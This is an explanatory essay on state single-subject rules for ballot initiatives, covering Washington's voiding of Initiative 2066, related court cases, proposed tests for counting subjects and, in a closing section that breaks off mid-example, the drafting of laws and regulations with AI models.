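The initiative's defenders replied that it was a permissible kind of omnibus legislation, combining different provisions to deal comprehensively with a single problem. The majority rejected this argument, but it has some force. A right to buy gas is of little use to the owner of a new house if the building code rules out a gas furnace. Someone who cares about gas could reasonably want both protections but see little point in having only one, and separate votes are a poor way to register that preference. The argument is weaker for the severability clause, since repealing that clause would not by itself have brought gas to anyone.

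The three dissenting justices described the single-subject requirement as a "low bar". In their view, all but one of the provisions related to protecting consumers' access to natural gas. They grouped the provisions by purpose, whereas the majority had grouped them by what they regulated.

Stephens says the rule's first purpose is to prevent "logrolling" and defines it as attaching unpopular provisions to more popular but unrelated ones. Gilbert would call that a rider. Kai Smith, a lawyer who argued against the initiative, made the same complaint, saying its sponsors had bundled something "seemingly popular" with provisions that were not (OPB, *Natural gas initiative ruled unconstitutional by Washington state Supreme Court*, 2026). Stephens says the rule is also meant to keep hidden subjects from becoming law unexamined and to let the public follow what lawmakers propose.

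Initiative 2066 doesn't look much like a logroll in Gilbert's sense, because all of its main parts favored natural gas and the same people probably liked most of them. The vote on the whole initiative was therefore a better guide to support for each part than it would have been for a bill full of local favors. But the initiative passed so narrowly that any part with two points less support than the whole would have lost on its own. The case for calling it a rider depends on whether it contained such a part.

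### Why the court kept none of it

When a court finds part of a law invalid, it has to decide whether the rest can stand, a question known as severability. Judges usually ask whether lawmakers would have passed the remainder alone and whether it works without the invalid part. Many laws contain a severability clause, in which the drafters ask the court to save whatever it can.

Initiative 2066 would have repealed a severability clause in the Decarbonization Act. Without that clause, a court that found one section of the act unlawful would have been more likely to strike down the rest. The majority held that it could not sever any of the initiative's provisions, so it voided the whole initiative.

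The Washington Supreme Court had reasoned the same way ten years earlier about Initiative 1366, which would have cut the state sales tax unless legislators proposed a constitutional amendment making taxes harder to raise. The court called this a logroll of unrelated measures and quoted the trial judge, who had said that nobody could tell how many people wanted the amendment and how many wanted the tax cut. *Washington*, a summary of the case by the law firm McDonald Hopkins, quotes the rule that the whole initiative is void if a court can't assess whether "either subject would have received majority support if voted on separately".

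The 2026 majority applied this to four subjects and wrote that it was "impossible for us to assess" which of them, if any, would have won alone.

Suppose, for example, that an initiative has two parts, A and B, and 52 of 100 voters approve it. People who like both parts vote Yes, and people who like neither vote No. Those who like only one part vote either way, depending on how strongly they feel. Each of the four electorates below could produce 52 Yes votes.

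| | Like both | Like only A | Like only B | Like neither | What would pass in separate votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electorate 1 | 30 | 30 | 10 | 30 | A (60 to 40) |
| Electorate 2 | 30 | 10 | 30 | 30 | B (60 to 40) |
| Electorate 3 | 35 | 10 | 10 | 45 | Neither |
| Electorate 4 | 45 | 10 | 10 | 35 | Both |

A court that sees only the 52 votes has four options, each right for just one electorate: keeping A for the first, keeping B for the second, voiding the whole initiative for the third, and leaving it intact for the fourth.

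The majority was therefore correct that it could not learn from the vote which parts were popular. But the same is true of nearly every package, including those with one subject. By the thresholds Jones and colleagues derived, no close election guarantees that any part of a package has majority support. Once Washington's court decides that an initiative has several substantial subjects, the test for keeping one of them is almost impossible to pass, so whether any part survives depends almost entirely on how the court counts subjects.

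The dissenters would have severed the one provision they considered unrelated and three sections that made undisclosed changes to existing laws, leaving the rest of the initiative in force. This amounts to a guess that voters would have approved the main subject without the extras. The guess is reasonable when an extra is minor, since few people can have voted for Initiative 2066 because of a severability clause. It is riskier for limits on air pollution agencies, which some voters may have cared about a great deal.

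Voiding the whole measure also gives drafters a reason to leave riders out. If courts always removed only the offending part, a drafter could add a rider to every popular initiative and risk losing only the rider. But voiding everything penalizes voters as well as drafters, and it deters only people who can predict what a court will count as a second subject. The justices disagreed about that in this case, and three of the nine thought that nearly all of the initiative covered a single subject.

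### What the ruling protected and what it cost

The ruling helped voters who wanted to keep gas available but did not want to weaken local air regulators. In 2024 they had to accept both or neither. Nobody knows whether there were enough of them to change the result.

Greg Lane of the Building Industry Association told OPB that the court had rejected "the clearly expressed will of Washington voters", nearly two million of whom had voted Yes. The vote showed support for the package as a whole, but not necessarily for each part. If most of those voters wanted every part, the ruling took away four things that a majority had chosen. The association said it had no plans to appeal.

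The sponsors could try again with narrower texts. But each initiative in Washington needs signatures equal to eight percent of the votes cast in the last election for governor, which is more than 300,000. If the sponsors wrote a separate initiative for each of the four subjects the majority counted, they would have to collect that many signatures four times.

Lane also argued that the decision puts many of the legislature's own laws in doubt, because the same standard applies to them. The constitution does treat initiatives and legislative acts alike, but legislators who lose an act on these grounds can pass its parts as separate bills in their next session, without collecting the signatures an initiative requires.

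Legislators sometimes save part of an initiative by enacting it themselves. In 1999 Washington's voters approved Initiative 695, which capped the yearly license fee for cars at $30 and required a popular vote on tax increases. The court voided it the next year for having two subjects. In its opinion, reproduced on FindLaw, the court said the rule was meant to spare people from having to vote for a law they dislike to get one they want. The legislature had enacted the $30 fee before the ruling, so voters kept the more popular half of the initiative. Supporters of Initiative 2066 have less reason to hope for this, because the Democrats who control the legislature wrote many of the policies it targeted.

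### Arizona lets a package go to voters

A month before the Washington decision, Arizona's supreme court rejected a similar challenge to Proposition 144, a package of changes to election law. Opponents said the measure improperly combined its provisions, but the court ruled that voters could decide on it as a single measure, as Fischer reported in *Court rules proposed election-law changes can go to Arizona voters*.

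Arizona has different rules for different kinds of measure. It adopted a single-subject rule for initiatives only in 2022, although Marshfield points out that the wording closely follows nineteenth-century models. Proposition 144 is a constitutional amendment, as its number shows, because Arizona reserves 100 to 199 for amendments. An older clause requires that people be able to vote separately on each amendment when an election includes more than one. The state's courts therefore ask whether a text is one amendment or several. They consider whether its parts share a topic and are related closely enough to stand or fall together.

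The Arizona ruling left the decision to voters, but they had to give a single yes or no to the whole measure. Someone who wanted one change to election law and opposed another had to decide which mattered more, as Swiss voters do when they vote on a whole act. The ruling also came eleven weeks before the election, so a decision the other way would not have set aside any votes.

Arizona's voters rejected a package and later accepted one of its parts. In 2006 the court allowed a single vote on an amendment that would have banned both same-sex marriage and any similar legal status for unmarried couples. About 52 percent voted No. Two years later the marriage ban returned without the second part, and about 56 percent voted Yes. The second election had a larger turnout and a different campaign, so the change in the text may not explain the whole difference. Still, the sponsors apparently learned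 from the defeat, without a court ruling, that they had asked for too much.

### Nebraska stops a petition

In Nebraska, an elected official, Secretary of State Bob Evnen, made the decision. On August 31, 2026, he ruled that a petition from Respect Nebraska Voters was too broad and broke the state's single-subject requirement. News From The States' *Evnen rules Respect Nebraska Voters petition violates single-subject requirement* (2026) describes the measure as an attempt to restrict legislation about voter-approved laws and about petitioning.

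Nebraska's constitution limits each initiative to one subject, and the state's courts require a "natural and necessary connection" between its parts. The two aims of this petition are easy to connect, since both would protect direct democracy from legislators. But a voter might want to stop lawmakers from undoing an initiative that has passed and still let them regulate how campaigns collect signatures. The rule protects that voter from having to accept both aims to get one.

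The harm to sponsors depends heavily on when the ruling comes. Evnen ruled nine weeks before the November election, but Nebraska requires sponsors to submit signatures four months before an election. Sponsors who learn in late August that their initiative covers two subjects can't split it and collect new signatures for the same ballot.

In an earlier Nebraska case, sponsors took four years to get back on the ballot. In 2020, they gathered enough signatures for an amendment on medical cannabis. Secretary of State Robert Evnen allowed it onto the ballot, but the state supreme court removed it that September because it combined a patient's right to use cannabis with rules for producing and selling it. The sponsors wrote two separate initiatives for 2022 but fell short on signatures. In 2024, both reached the ballot. About 71 percent of voters approved legal use, and about 67 percent approved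 a system to regulate the supply.

Separate votes showed that most voters supported each part, which a vote on the 2020 measure could not have shown. But the two results were so similar, and so far above half, that a combined measure would very probably have passed in 2024 too. Here the rule delayed what most voters wanted by at least one election, perhaps two, and protected few people from a choice they disliked.

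Marshfield proposes that courts should sometimes divide an initiative into separate ballot questions instead of striking it. In Nebraska in 2020, this could have given voters their two questions four years sooner, without new petitions. Division only works before an election, so it could not have saved Initiative 2066 after the vote. Sponsors who regard their text as a bargain, and would rather lose all of it than win half, would also object. Some parts of an initiative also make poor ballot questions. Divided along the majority's lines, Initiative 2066 would have become four questions, one of them asking Washington's voters whether to repeal the severability clause of the Decarbonization Act.

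## Can a court tell how many subjects a measure has?

Washington's justices all read the same 21 pages but split over Initiative 2066. The constitution could not settle their disagreement because no state constitution defines "subject". Any two provisions share a subject if a court describes that subject broadly enough. Marshfield quotes Montana's supreme court, which said an initiative to "improve Montana's government" could amend almost every part of the state constitution and still have a single subject. A court can also split almost any provision into several subjects by describing them narrowly enough.

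Forty-three state constitutions have a single-subject rule for legislatures, and courts have issued thousands of decisions about it. In *The Single-Subject Rule*, Briffault concludes that neither judges nor commentators have found a clear and consistent definition of a single subject.

### A lenient test and a strict one

California's courts ask whether the parts of an initiative are "reasonably germane" to each other or to a common purpose. According to *The Politics of Plebiscites* (Hicks, 2011), they rarely removed an initiative under this test between 1949 and 1990. The Political Reform Act of 1974, which survived, ran to twenty thousand words. It limited candidates' spending, regulated lobbyists, set conflict-of-interest rules and fixed the order of candidates on the ballot.

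Florida's courts require an initiative to have a "logical and natural oneness of purpose". They justify this stricter test by saying that an initiative skips the hearings and bargaining that a bill goes through. In 1998 the state's supreme court rejected an initiative that would have given patients a free choice of health care provider. The initiative banned limits on that choice "by law or contract", and the court counted laws and contracts as two subjects. In 1994 the court had said that a measure asked voters ten questions because it listed ten grounds on which Florida could forbid discrimination, such as race, age and marital status.

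The strict test can also catch what looks like a real rider. Another 1994 initiative would have restored the Everglades, a wetland in Florida, and made the sugar industry pay for the work. The court noted that many supporters of the restoration might think it unfair to charge one industry for all of it. But the two parts were also closely related, since the charge would have funded the restoration.

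On one day in March 2006, the same court ruled on two more initiatives. One would have transferred redistricting from the legislature to a commission limited to drawing single-member districts. The court rejected it because it considered state and congressional districts separate subjects, and the single-member requirement different from both. The other initiative limited marriage to one man and one woman and also prevented civil unions with similar rights. The court upheld it because both parts concerned marriage.

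The court would have found one subject in the districting measure, the drawing of districts, if it had described that measure as broadly as the marriage measure, and it would have found two in the marriage measure if it had described both narrowly. Hasen and Matsusaka note that a Georgia court found two subjects in a very similar marriage measure, until the state's supreme court reversed it. Arizona's voters may also have seen two, since they rejected a combined ban in 2006 and approved the ban on same-sex marriage alone in 2008.

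### Asking what voters' opinions depend on

In 2010 Cooter and Gilbert proposed that courts stop looking for subjects in the text of a measure and look for them in voters' preferences instead. Under their test, a challenge would go roughly as follows:

1. The challengers identify two provisions that they think voters should decide separately.
2. They present evidence, probably a poll, on whether people's opinion of one provision depends on whether the other becomes law.
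3. If most voters could decide on one without knowing the fate of the other, their preferences are separable. The court finds two subjects, and the provisions may not share a ballot question.
4. If most voters could not, the court finds one subject and leaves the provisions together.

A weak connection is not enough to keep two provisions in the same measure. Hicks adds that Cooter and Gilbert would hold constitutional amendments to a higher standard than ordinary laws, because constitutions are supposed to last.

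The test avoids separate votes in cases like the swimming pool and the tennis court, where voting separately can leave most people with their last choice. When preferences are separable, the test requires a rider to win a majority on its own.

*Chaos, Direct Democracy, and the Single Subject Rule* (Cooter and Gilbert 2006), an earlier draft, proposed a different test. A court would first group provisions that need each other to work, such as a tax and the program it funds, and then decide whether each group would pass alone. Suppose an initiative closes schools on Lincoln's birthday and builds a library, and 70 percent of voters like each idea. The 2006 test would allow the initiative because each part would pass alone. The 2010 test would separate the two parts because few people's opinion of the library depends on the school calendar.

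Under the older test, judges must predict the result of an election that never took place. The draft suggests they could use evidence such as earlier defeats of the same provisions and records of bargaining between sponsors. In 1991, for example, a California appeals court treated the legislature's earlier rejection of all five parts of an initiative, each considered separately, as a sign of logrolling.

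### Why stability matters to Cooter and Gilbert

The 2006 draft's argument against logrolls goes beyond the harm a bad bargain may do. Its example has three voters and three projects. Each voter gains 10 from a favorite project and loses 2 or 3 from each of the others. The table shows what the possible packages are worth to them.

| | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 8 | 7 | −5 | 10 |
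| B and C | −5 | 8 | 7 | 10 |
| A and C | 7 | −5 | 8 | 10 |
| All three | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose an initiative enacts A and B. Voters 2 and 3 would rather have B and C, so a new initiative can replace the first. Voters 1 and 3 then prefer A and C, and once A and C are enacted, voters 1 and 2 prefer A and B again. Economists call this cycling. Legislators can stop it by refusing to reopen a question or by bargaining until they agree on all three projects, but voters can do neither. But if voters have to vote on each project separately, each one loses two to one and the cycle never starts.

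In this example, separate votes lead to a stable result, the bottom row, but its total is zero, while every package in the cycle is worth 10. Cooter and Gilbert also admit that real cycling is hard to observe, because an electorate that keeps reversing itself may just have changed its mind. Sponsors would have to collect new signatures for each turn of the cycle, which would at least slow it down.

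The draft recommends more lenient review of laws that come from a legislature. When voters accept or reject an act that representatives have already bargained over, it advises courts to let logrolls stand and act only against riders. On this view, a Swiss-style veto referendum on a whole law needs much less policing than an initiative.

### The test applied to a city charter

In 2010 a group called Save Our Tulsa petitioned to change the charter of Tulsa, Oklahoma. Its main proposals would have done four things:

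- made the mayor a member of the nine-seat city council, with a vote to break ties
- added three council members elected by the whole city
- moved city elections to the same dates as state and federal ones
- removed party labels from city elections

Opponents sued under the single-subject rule. A local judge ruled for the sponsors, reasoning that the proposals were germane to one plan for restructuring the council.

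Hicks, who had advised the opponents' lawyers, worked out how a judge might have used Cooter and Gilbert's test instead. In his example, a poll finds that 75 percent of residents want the mayor on the council but only 38 percent want the three new members, and the judge concludes that the two proposals are separable. This poll would suit the 2006 test because it measures each proposal's popularity, but it doesn't show whether anyone's opinion of one proposal depends on the other.

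A poll for the 2010 test would ask each person whether the mayor should break ties if the council has nine members, and whether the mayor should do so if it has twelve. Anyone who answers the two questions differently has preferences that are not separable. The sponsors had made a similar point in court, arguing that a council of nine can't tie when everyone votes, so a tie-breaking mayor makes little sense unless the council grows.

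Most people might still answer both questions the same way, perhaps because they like or dislike the mayor. The test would then separate two proposals that work best together, because it depends on what voters think rather than how the parts of a law operate. The election dates are an easier case, since hardly anyone's opinion of them could depend on the number of council seats. They would need their own question.

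A complete poll would be impractical even for this petition. A person's opinion of one proposal could depend on which of the eight possible outcomes occurs for the other three, so the poll would need 32 questions to cover all four proposals. The pollster would have to guess which connections between proposals matter, and the two sides in a lawsuit would guess differently.

### Objections and a reply

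Hasen and Matsusaka argue that the test would block good logrolls along with bad ones. In their example of two projects, each worth 100, voters have separable preferences, so a court would have to split the package, and both projects would fail. The test could also override a large majority. Suppose most voters support a measure that covers both same-sex marriage and civil unions, and want to decide the two together. If 51 percent tell a pollster that the issues are not linked, a judge would have to take the measure off the ballot.

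They also doubt that the test would make ballots easier to understand. It would allow a complicated measure whose parts depend on each other but remove the library and the school holiday, which anyone can understand.

Hasen and Matsusaka also have practical objections to using polls. The wording of a question affects the answers, and campaigns would have a reason to influence them. They imagine an advertisement that calls marriage and civil unions the "same issue", which might change the legal result as well as the vote. On a topic like redistricting, many people have no settled opinion for a poll to measure. A judge with two contradictory polls would probably fall back on intuition.

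Cooter and Gilbert reply that one good logroll proves little. They expect the average logroll to do harm, because voters cannot bargain with each other and the sponsors who write initiatives do not represent them.

They write that an inefficient logroll "fails to maximize and may decrease aggregate utility", but their reasoning supports the first claim better than the second. A package can fall short of the best possible bargain and still improve on the old law, as every pair of projects in their table does. Neither side has measured the average effect of such packages. In *What's Next for the Single Subject Rule?*, a 2011 post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, Matsusaka and Hasen wrote that they knew of no study showing that initiatives with several subjects had harmed the public.

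The reply is more persuasive about judges. Evidence can help to answer whether opinions are separable, but not how broad a subject should be. Cooter and Gilbert therefore expect fewer unclear cases and fewer lawsuits, since sponsors could check their drafts before collecting signatures. They also point out that ideology already influences judges under the existing tests, and they see no reason a new test would make this worse.

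Polls would cost money, which might discourage weak lawsuits but would also favor the richer side, as Hicks notes. Courts have not adopted the proposal, according to Marshfield, so nobody knows how it would work in practice.

### How judges vote

Matsusaka and Hasen had another reason to distrust strict tests. They collected 765 votes by appellate judges in 154 single-subject cases from 1997 to 2006 and examined whether judges were more likely to uphold initiatives they probably liked.

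The Volokh Conspiracy's *Judges' Political Preferences Seem to Explain Voting in Single Subject Cases* (2011) explains the method. The researchers classified each judge as a Democrat or a Republican, using the nominating governor's party if they had no better evidence, and each initiative as liberal, conservative or neither. They counted Democrats as agreeing with liberal initiatives and Republicans as agreeing with conservative ones. They then compared three states that enforce the single-subject rule strictly with two that enforce it leniently.

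| Share of votes to uphold the initiative | Judge probably agreed with the policy | Judge probably disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Strict states (Colorado, Florida, Oregon) | 83.2% | 41.1% |
| Lenient states (California, Washington) | 88.3% | 80.6% |

Strict enforcement hardly changed how judges treated initiatives they probably liked. But judges in strict states supported initiatives they probably disliked only half as often as judges in lenient states did. The pattern remained when the researchers controlled for the initiative's length, the court's level and how soon the judge faced an election.

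The classification is crude because party only roughly predicts a judge's view of one policy. The researchers also apparently counted every pairing outside their definition of agreement as disagreement, including votes on gambling measures with no clear ideology.

Differences between the initiatives might also explain part of the gap. About 70 percent of the judges were Democrats and 57 percent of the initiatives were conservative, so most of the "disagree" votes probably came from Democrats judging conservative measures. If conservative sponsors had drafted their measures more carelessly, impartial judges would also have rejected more of them.

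Careless drafting is unlikely to explain the whole gap, though. Even if impartial judges had upheld every liberal initiative and rejected all the others, the gap between the two columns would have been about 39 points. This assumes that the strict states had the same mix of judges and initiatives as the full sample, and that judges of both parties heard the same cases. The actual gap was 42 points, and real courts treated conservative initiatives far less harshly than these imagined judges would have.

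The comparison between strict and lenient enforcement is weaker, because it sets three states against two, and those states differ in other ways. Matsusaka and Hasen think politics shapes rulings when judges have to decide without a neutral principle to guide them, but they do not accuse judges of cheating.

Gilbert reached a milder conclusion in a 2011 study. According to Marshfield, Gilbert used a new method to determine the legally correct outcome in a sample of single-subject cases, and found that both law and ideology influenced judges. Matsusaka and Hasen criticized the study. Any such method depends on these cases having a correct answer, which is part of what the two sides dispute.

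The two studies are easier to reconcile than their authors' argument suggests. Party influenced many of the judges' votes but did not decide all of them. Even in the strict states, judges upheld about two in five of the initiatives they probably disliked and rejected about one in six of those they probably liked.

### Can a lenient test stay lenient?

Marshfield wants courts to let an initiative on general policy go to voters whenever a reasonable person could name a subject that connects its parts. He would keep strict review for initiatives that benefit particular people or places. One of his examples is an initiative that legalizes marijuana but lets only four counties license and tax its sale. Voters in those counties have a private reason to support the package, and voters elsewhere might want legalization without the four counties' privilege.

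His model for ordinary cases is Washington's "rational unity" test. In 2003 the state's supreme court used it to uphold an initiative that banned certain animal traps and two poisons. Opponents argued that a voter could want to ban the poisons but keep the traps. The court answered that both bans concerned methods of trapping and killing animals.

Marshfield's article came out in May 2026, and that September the same court voided Initiative 2066. The majority still had the older decisions on rational unity to guide it. Washington's record had looked lenient for years, but its judges' restraint may have come more from habit than from the wording of the test.

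### Whether voters need the protection

Courts often say that a strict rule protects voters from confusion. Marshfield replies that voters can judge a complicated package without reading it, as long as a competitive campaign gives them shortcuts. For example, someone who cares about forests can find out what the Sierra Club, an environmental group, thinks of a forestry initiative, or find out what the timber industry thinks and vote the other way.

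His main evidence is a survey by the political scientist Arthur Lupia. In November 1988, Californians voted on five rival car insurance initiatives after consumer groups, insurers and trial lawyers fought an intense campaign. One of them, Proposition 104, was 122 pages long and combined a no-fault insurance system with price controls, limits on lawyers' fees and much else.

Lupia questioned people on election day and sorted them by how much they knew about the initiatives. He then divided those who knew little by whether they had used a well-known shortcut. The table shows the percentage in each group who voted Yes.

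| | Well informed | Poorly informed, used a shortcut | Poorly informed, no shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposition 100 | 53 | 53 | 27 |
| Proposition 101 | 8 | 5 | 15 |
| Proposition 103 | 72.5 | 73 | 26 |
| Proposition 104 | 17 | 17 | 34 |
| Proposition 106 | 11 | 12.5 | 45 |

People who used a shortcut voted almost exactly like people who knew the details. People with neither a shortcut nor detailed knowledge voted very differently, and gave more support to Proposition 106 than to Proposition 103, the consumer groups' measure and the only one of the five that passed.

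The first two columns are strikingly similar, but Lupia did not assign shortcuts at random. People who knew where the insurers stood may have differed from other poorly informed voters in education or interest in politics. The campaign also informed people unusually well, yet by Lupia's account the insurers almost managed to obscure the shortcuts. Marshfield cites later research that supports the finding and a few studies that complicate it. Oregon's 2026 transport vote had no organized Yes campaign, which shows that competition is not guaranteed.

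A bigger difficulty for the argument about bundles is that the survey provides hardly any evidence about whether a majority wanted each part of a measure. It is good evidence against the claim that long measures confuse people, because it shows that poorly informed people can vote as if they were well informed. But well-informed people also had to answer Yes or No to all 122 pages of Proposition 104. A voter who understood every clause and liked half of them faced the same problem as a Swiss voter who likes half of an act. Californians in 1988 also had five packages to compare, while most ballots offer only one.

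Marshfield also answers the complaint about bundles by arguing that a majority that votes for a package prefers it to the existing law. He imagines that 10 percent of voters want no limits on abortion, 41 percent want it legal until the fetus could survive outside the womb, and 49 percent want to keep a stricter law. An initiative that follows the middle group's view could pass with 51 percent, although most of the electorate would rather have something else. Florida, where he sets the example, requires 60 percent for an amendment. A court that looks for any voter who might accept one part and reject another could call this initiative a logroll and remove it from the ballot, which would leave in place a law that 51 percent of voters like less.

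The example is a good argument against the strictest version of the rule, but it involves a compromise on one scale. Riders are harder to defend this way, because a majority that prefers the package to the existing law can still be better off without the rider, as in Gilbert's committee example.

Marshfield accepts that voters who dislike part of an initiative usually can't afford to qualify a better one. He sees this as a reason to allow packages, since several groups can share the cost of a campaign that none could pay for alone. Cost-sharing helps groups that have a reason to cooperate, but it does little for voters who were never part of the deal.

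### Dividing a measure instead of striking it

A court that finds two subjects usually takes the whole measure off the ballot. Marshfield points out that such a court has already decided where the measure divides, and could order two ballot questions instead.

In 1996, Nevada's supreme court split an initiative that set term limits for both judges and other elected officials. Nevada voters must approve such an amendment at two elections, and they had approved the combined version in 1994. Before the second vote, an association of judges asked the court to remove the initiative from the ballot. The court found that the combined question misled voters and ordered a separate question for judges. That November, voters approved term limits for the other officials and rejected them for judges.

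This is unusually direct evidence that a package had hidden a difference of opinion. In 1994, people who wanted limits for politicians could get them only by accepting limits for judges too. But besides splitting the measure, the court supplied wording for the ballot and ordered an explanation warning that an appointed judge might have to leave after less than three years. That warning may have reduced support for the judges' question more than the split alone would have. The justices also had a personal interest in the result, since the limits would have applied to them.

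Division doesn't spare a court from counting subjects, but it makes some mistakes cheaper. If a court wrongly strikes a measure, voters decide nothing and the sponsors have to start again. If it wrongly divides one, voters still decide on every part. The remedy has its own problems, several of which Marshfield acknowledges:

- People signed a petition for the whole measure, and some might not have signed for either half.
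- Sponsors may draft more loosely if the worst they expect is a second ballot question.
- A court may break up a bargain, so Marshfield would let sponsors withdraw a measure after a court divides it.

In their 2006 draft, Cooter and Gilbert propose that courts strike riders from measures voters have approved and keep the popular provisions. Hasen and Matsusaka think sponsors could abuse the removal of provisions after a vote. Sponsors could add an attractive provision to win the election, expecting a court to strike it and leave the part they really wanted.

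Cooter and Gilbert's 2010 question may be more useful for dividing measures than for striking them down. A judge who asks which of the voters' opinions depend on each other learns where a measure can be split with little harm. In Tulsa, the election dates could have gone on a separate question without affecting anything else. The tie-breaking vote and the new council seats were more closely connected, but a court could still have separated them by providing that the mayor would gain the vote only if residents also approved the seats.

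## AI-drafted policy: veto the package or its provisions?

People wrote Tulsa's charter changes and Washington's gas initiative, and their sponsors could argue in court that the parts belonged together. AI models now draft some laws and regulations too. Anyone who objects to an AI-drafted text faces the same question of how much of it a veto can strike, but the question is harder to answer because a model can write dozens of provisions in minutes, and some may be ones nobody asked for.

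In 2023 Ramiro Rosário, a city councillor in Porto Alegre, in southern Brazil, wanted to stop the city charging people for a new water meter after a theft. He gave ChatGPT a 289-character request and got back a bill with eight articles, according to Global Voices' *A Brazilian municipality has approved a bill written by ChatGPT* (2024). The draft also exempted the owner from water bills until the city replaced the meter. Rosário had not requested this provision, but he liked it and kept it.

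Rosário revealed how he had written the bill only after the council had passed it unanimously and the mayor had signed it. He told the Associated Press, in a report carried by The Independent, that the bill would not even have reached a vote if he had said so earlier.

### Who approves the text

Staff in the US Congress use Claude and ChatGPT to draft bills, and House rules do not forbid it, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). An office of lawyers then turns the drafts into workable legislation. Stan (2026), in *AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write*, quotes a person who has advised the office and thinks its lawyers spend longer repairing AI drafts than they would writing the bills themselves. The office had 78 attorneys in 2025 and prepared 30,494 bills in the 2023–24 Congress, almost three times as many as members introduced.

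ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the US Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini. Gregory Zerzan, the department's general counsel, wanted to get from an idea to a complete draft in 30 days. "We want good enough," he told colleagues. At a demonstration, Gemini produced a document that looked like the notice of a proposed rule but seemed to lack the text of the rule itself. One employee thought afterward that staff would become proofreaders. Another said the department had already used AI to draft an aviation rule, which was still unpublished.

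The Trump administration had earlier promoted AI for choosing which regulations to repeal. Open Banker's *AI for Federal Rulemaking* cites a press report that one tool completed "decisions on 1,083 regulatory sections" at the housing department in under two weeks. According to the Center for Progressive Reform, the housing department and the consumer finance regulator used a tool called SweetREX. Officials presumed its recommendations were correct, and staff who disagreed had to explain why in writing. But the administrative law blog Notice & Comment reports that the wave of repeals the planners expected had not arrived by early 2026.

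The United Arab Emirates has the most ambitious plan. In April 2025 it announced that AI would help write new laws and revise old ones (Akin Gump, *UAE Set to Use AI to Write Laws*, 2025). A white paper followed in January 2026, written by the cabinet's secretariat with the AI company Presight and the consultancy PwC (Middle East AI News, *UAE unveils regulatory intelligence ecosystem whitepaper*). It proposes a "digital twin", a live, machine-readable copy of all the country's law. Officials could use it to check how a planned law would interact with existing ones, and have AI draft text for people to review (Pinsent Masons, *UAE explores AI-assisted law making and ‘dynamic’ regulatory regime*).

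IE University's *AI to draft legislation?* reports that Albania uses AI to align its laws with European Union law. The package comes from outside Albania, because a country that wants to join the EU has to accept EU law as a whole.

| | What AI helps to draft | Who approves the text | Who can reject part of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Porto Alegre | A city ordinance | The council and the mayor | Councillors, by amendment, and the mayor |
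| US Congress | Bills | Both chambers and the president | Members, when the rules allow amendments |
| US Department of Transportation | Federal regulations | The department, after a White House review | Officials beforehand, or a court afterwards |
| United Arab Emirates | Federal laws | The cabinet and the emirates' rulers | The same people |
| Albania | Laws that follow EU standards | Parliament | Members of parliament |

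In all five cases, the power to remove a single provision belongs mainly to officials, legislators and judges. Members of the public can comment on a proposed American regulation section by section, but they can't strike any of it. Under a 1996 law, Congress can overturn a new regulation by passing a resolution, but it has to reject the whole regulation, and the agency may not then issue one that is substantially the same.

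A popular veto can also apply to AI-drafted text. NPR's *A California lawmaker wants to stop AI from being used to write* (2026) reports that Alexander Kolodin, an Arizona legislator, used ChatGPT in 2024 to help draft part of a bill on political deepfakes. Arizona is one of the states where citizens can generally petition against part of an act.

### Citizens as editors

The philosopher Philip Pettit has compared citizens in a democracy to both authors and editors. They act as authors when they elect lawmakers and choose between their programs, and as editors when they contest what those lawmakers produce. A newspaper editor doesn't write the articles but can query them, send them back or refuse to print them.

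Pettit had in mind courts, ombudsmen and public consultations, where one person with a good objection can win. He distrusted direct votes because a majority can use them to dominate everyone else. A popular veto is therefore only roughly what he meant by editing, and it doesn't help someone whose objection is sound but unpopular.

The comparison is still useful for considering how much of a text a veto should remove. An editor who could only print or reject whole articles would have to let bad paragraphs through or reject good ones. But a competent editor also checks whether cutting one paragraph makes a later one meaningless, and gives the author a chance to revise. A vote that strikes one section of an act includes neither step unless the law provides for it.

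With AI drafting, a provision may also end up in a policy without anyone having deliberately chosen it. If staff at the Transportation Department proofread what Gemini writes, they are acting as editors, as are the officials who approve the result and, last, the citizens.

### Longer laws and hidden provisions

Sanders and Schneier (2025), in *AI Will Write Complex Laws*, expect AI to make laws longer and more detailed. They think legislators already want more detail. One study they cite found that major US laws passed under divided government were 65 percent more complex than similar laws passed when one party controlled both branches. Legislators who distrust the president write more of the details into law to give his agencies less discretion. Congress has had another reason to be specific since 2024, when the Supreme Court overturned a doctrine that had given agencies broad power to fill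 gaps in statutes.

Legislators have lacked the staff to write all this detail and have often borrowed text from lobbyists. AI lets them draft it with little staff time. Sanders and Schneier note that a model can write about crop machinery as easily as about street lighting, which lets a legislator cover more topics at once.

*How AI Could Write Our Laws*, an earlier essay by the same two writers from Schneier on Security, is about small provisions that serve a narrow interest, which the political scientist Amy McKay calls "microlegislation". McKay studied 564 amendments that a Senate committee considered for the 2009 health care bill and found that an amendment was more likely to pass if the groups behind it had given money to senators on the committee.

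Sanders and Schneier describe how software might automate this kind of lobbying. It would generate a huge number of small changes to a bill and predict which ones a human reader would miss the importance of. It would also estimate how much money each change would make for the client and identify which legislators to approach. In their 2023 essay, they called lobbyists' use of such tools hypothetical.

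Models have improved enormously since then, but public examples are hard to find. In *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?*, McQue interviewed Monique Priestley, a Vermont legislator. Priestley said policy staff were worried that lobbyists might bring AI-written amendments straight to a committee, so that text could pass without any lawyer having read it. She did not know of a case, but that is weak reassurance because such an amendment is meant to go unnoticed.

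The first remedy in Sanders and Schneier's essay is to rely less on omnibus bills. They want narrower bills and more time for public review after amendments. A budget bill has to pass, so members can't risk it by fighting over one bad clause, as House members found with the senators' right to sue over phone records. Narrower bills shrink the package before anyone votes on it, while a finer veto helps only afterwards, and only against provisions that someone has found. A clause that a model selected because readers would miss it could easily go unnoticed past a deadline like Oregon's 90 days, whether the veto covers words, sections or whole acts.

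Opponents can use the same AI tools to find loopholes that drafters use to write them. A model that reads every section of a long act could flag them in time for petitioners to respond. It is unclear which side gains more, but the drafters know what they are hiding and can start earlier.

### An act with four provisions

In this invented example, a legislature asks an AI model to draft an energy act and passes the draft, which has four provisions. The first puts a levy on electricity bills, and the second spends the money on grants to insulate homes. The third, a data standard, makes energy companies publish their prices in one format. The fourth, a rider, exempts one network company from safety inspections.

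| Provision | Worth to a typical citizen |
|---|---|
| Levy | −2 |
| Grants | 6 if the levy pays for them, otherwise 0 |
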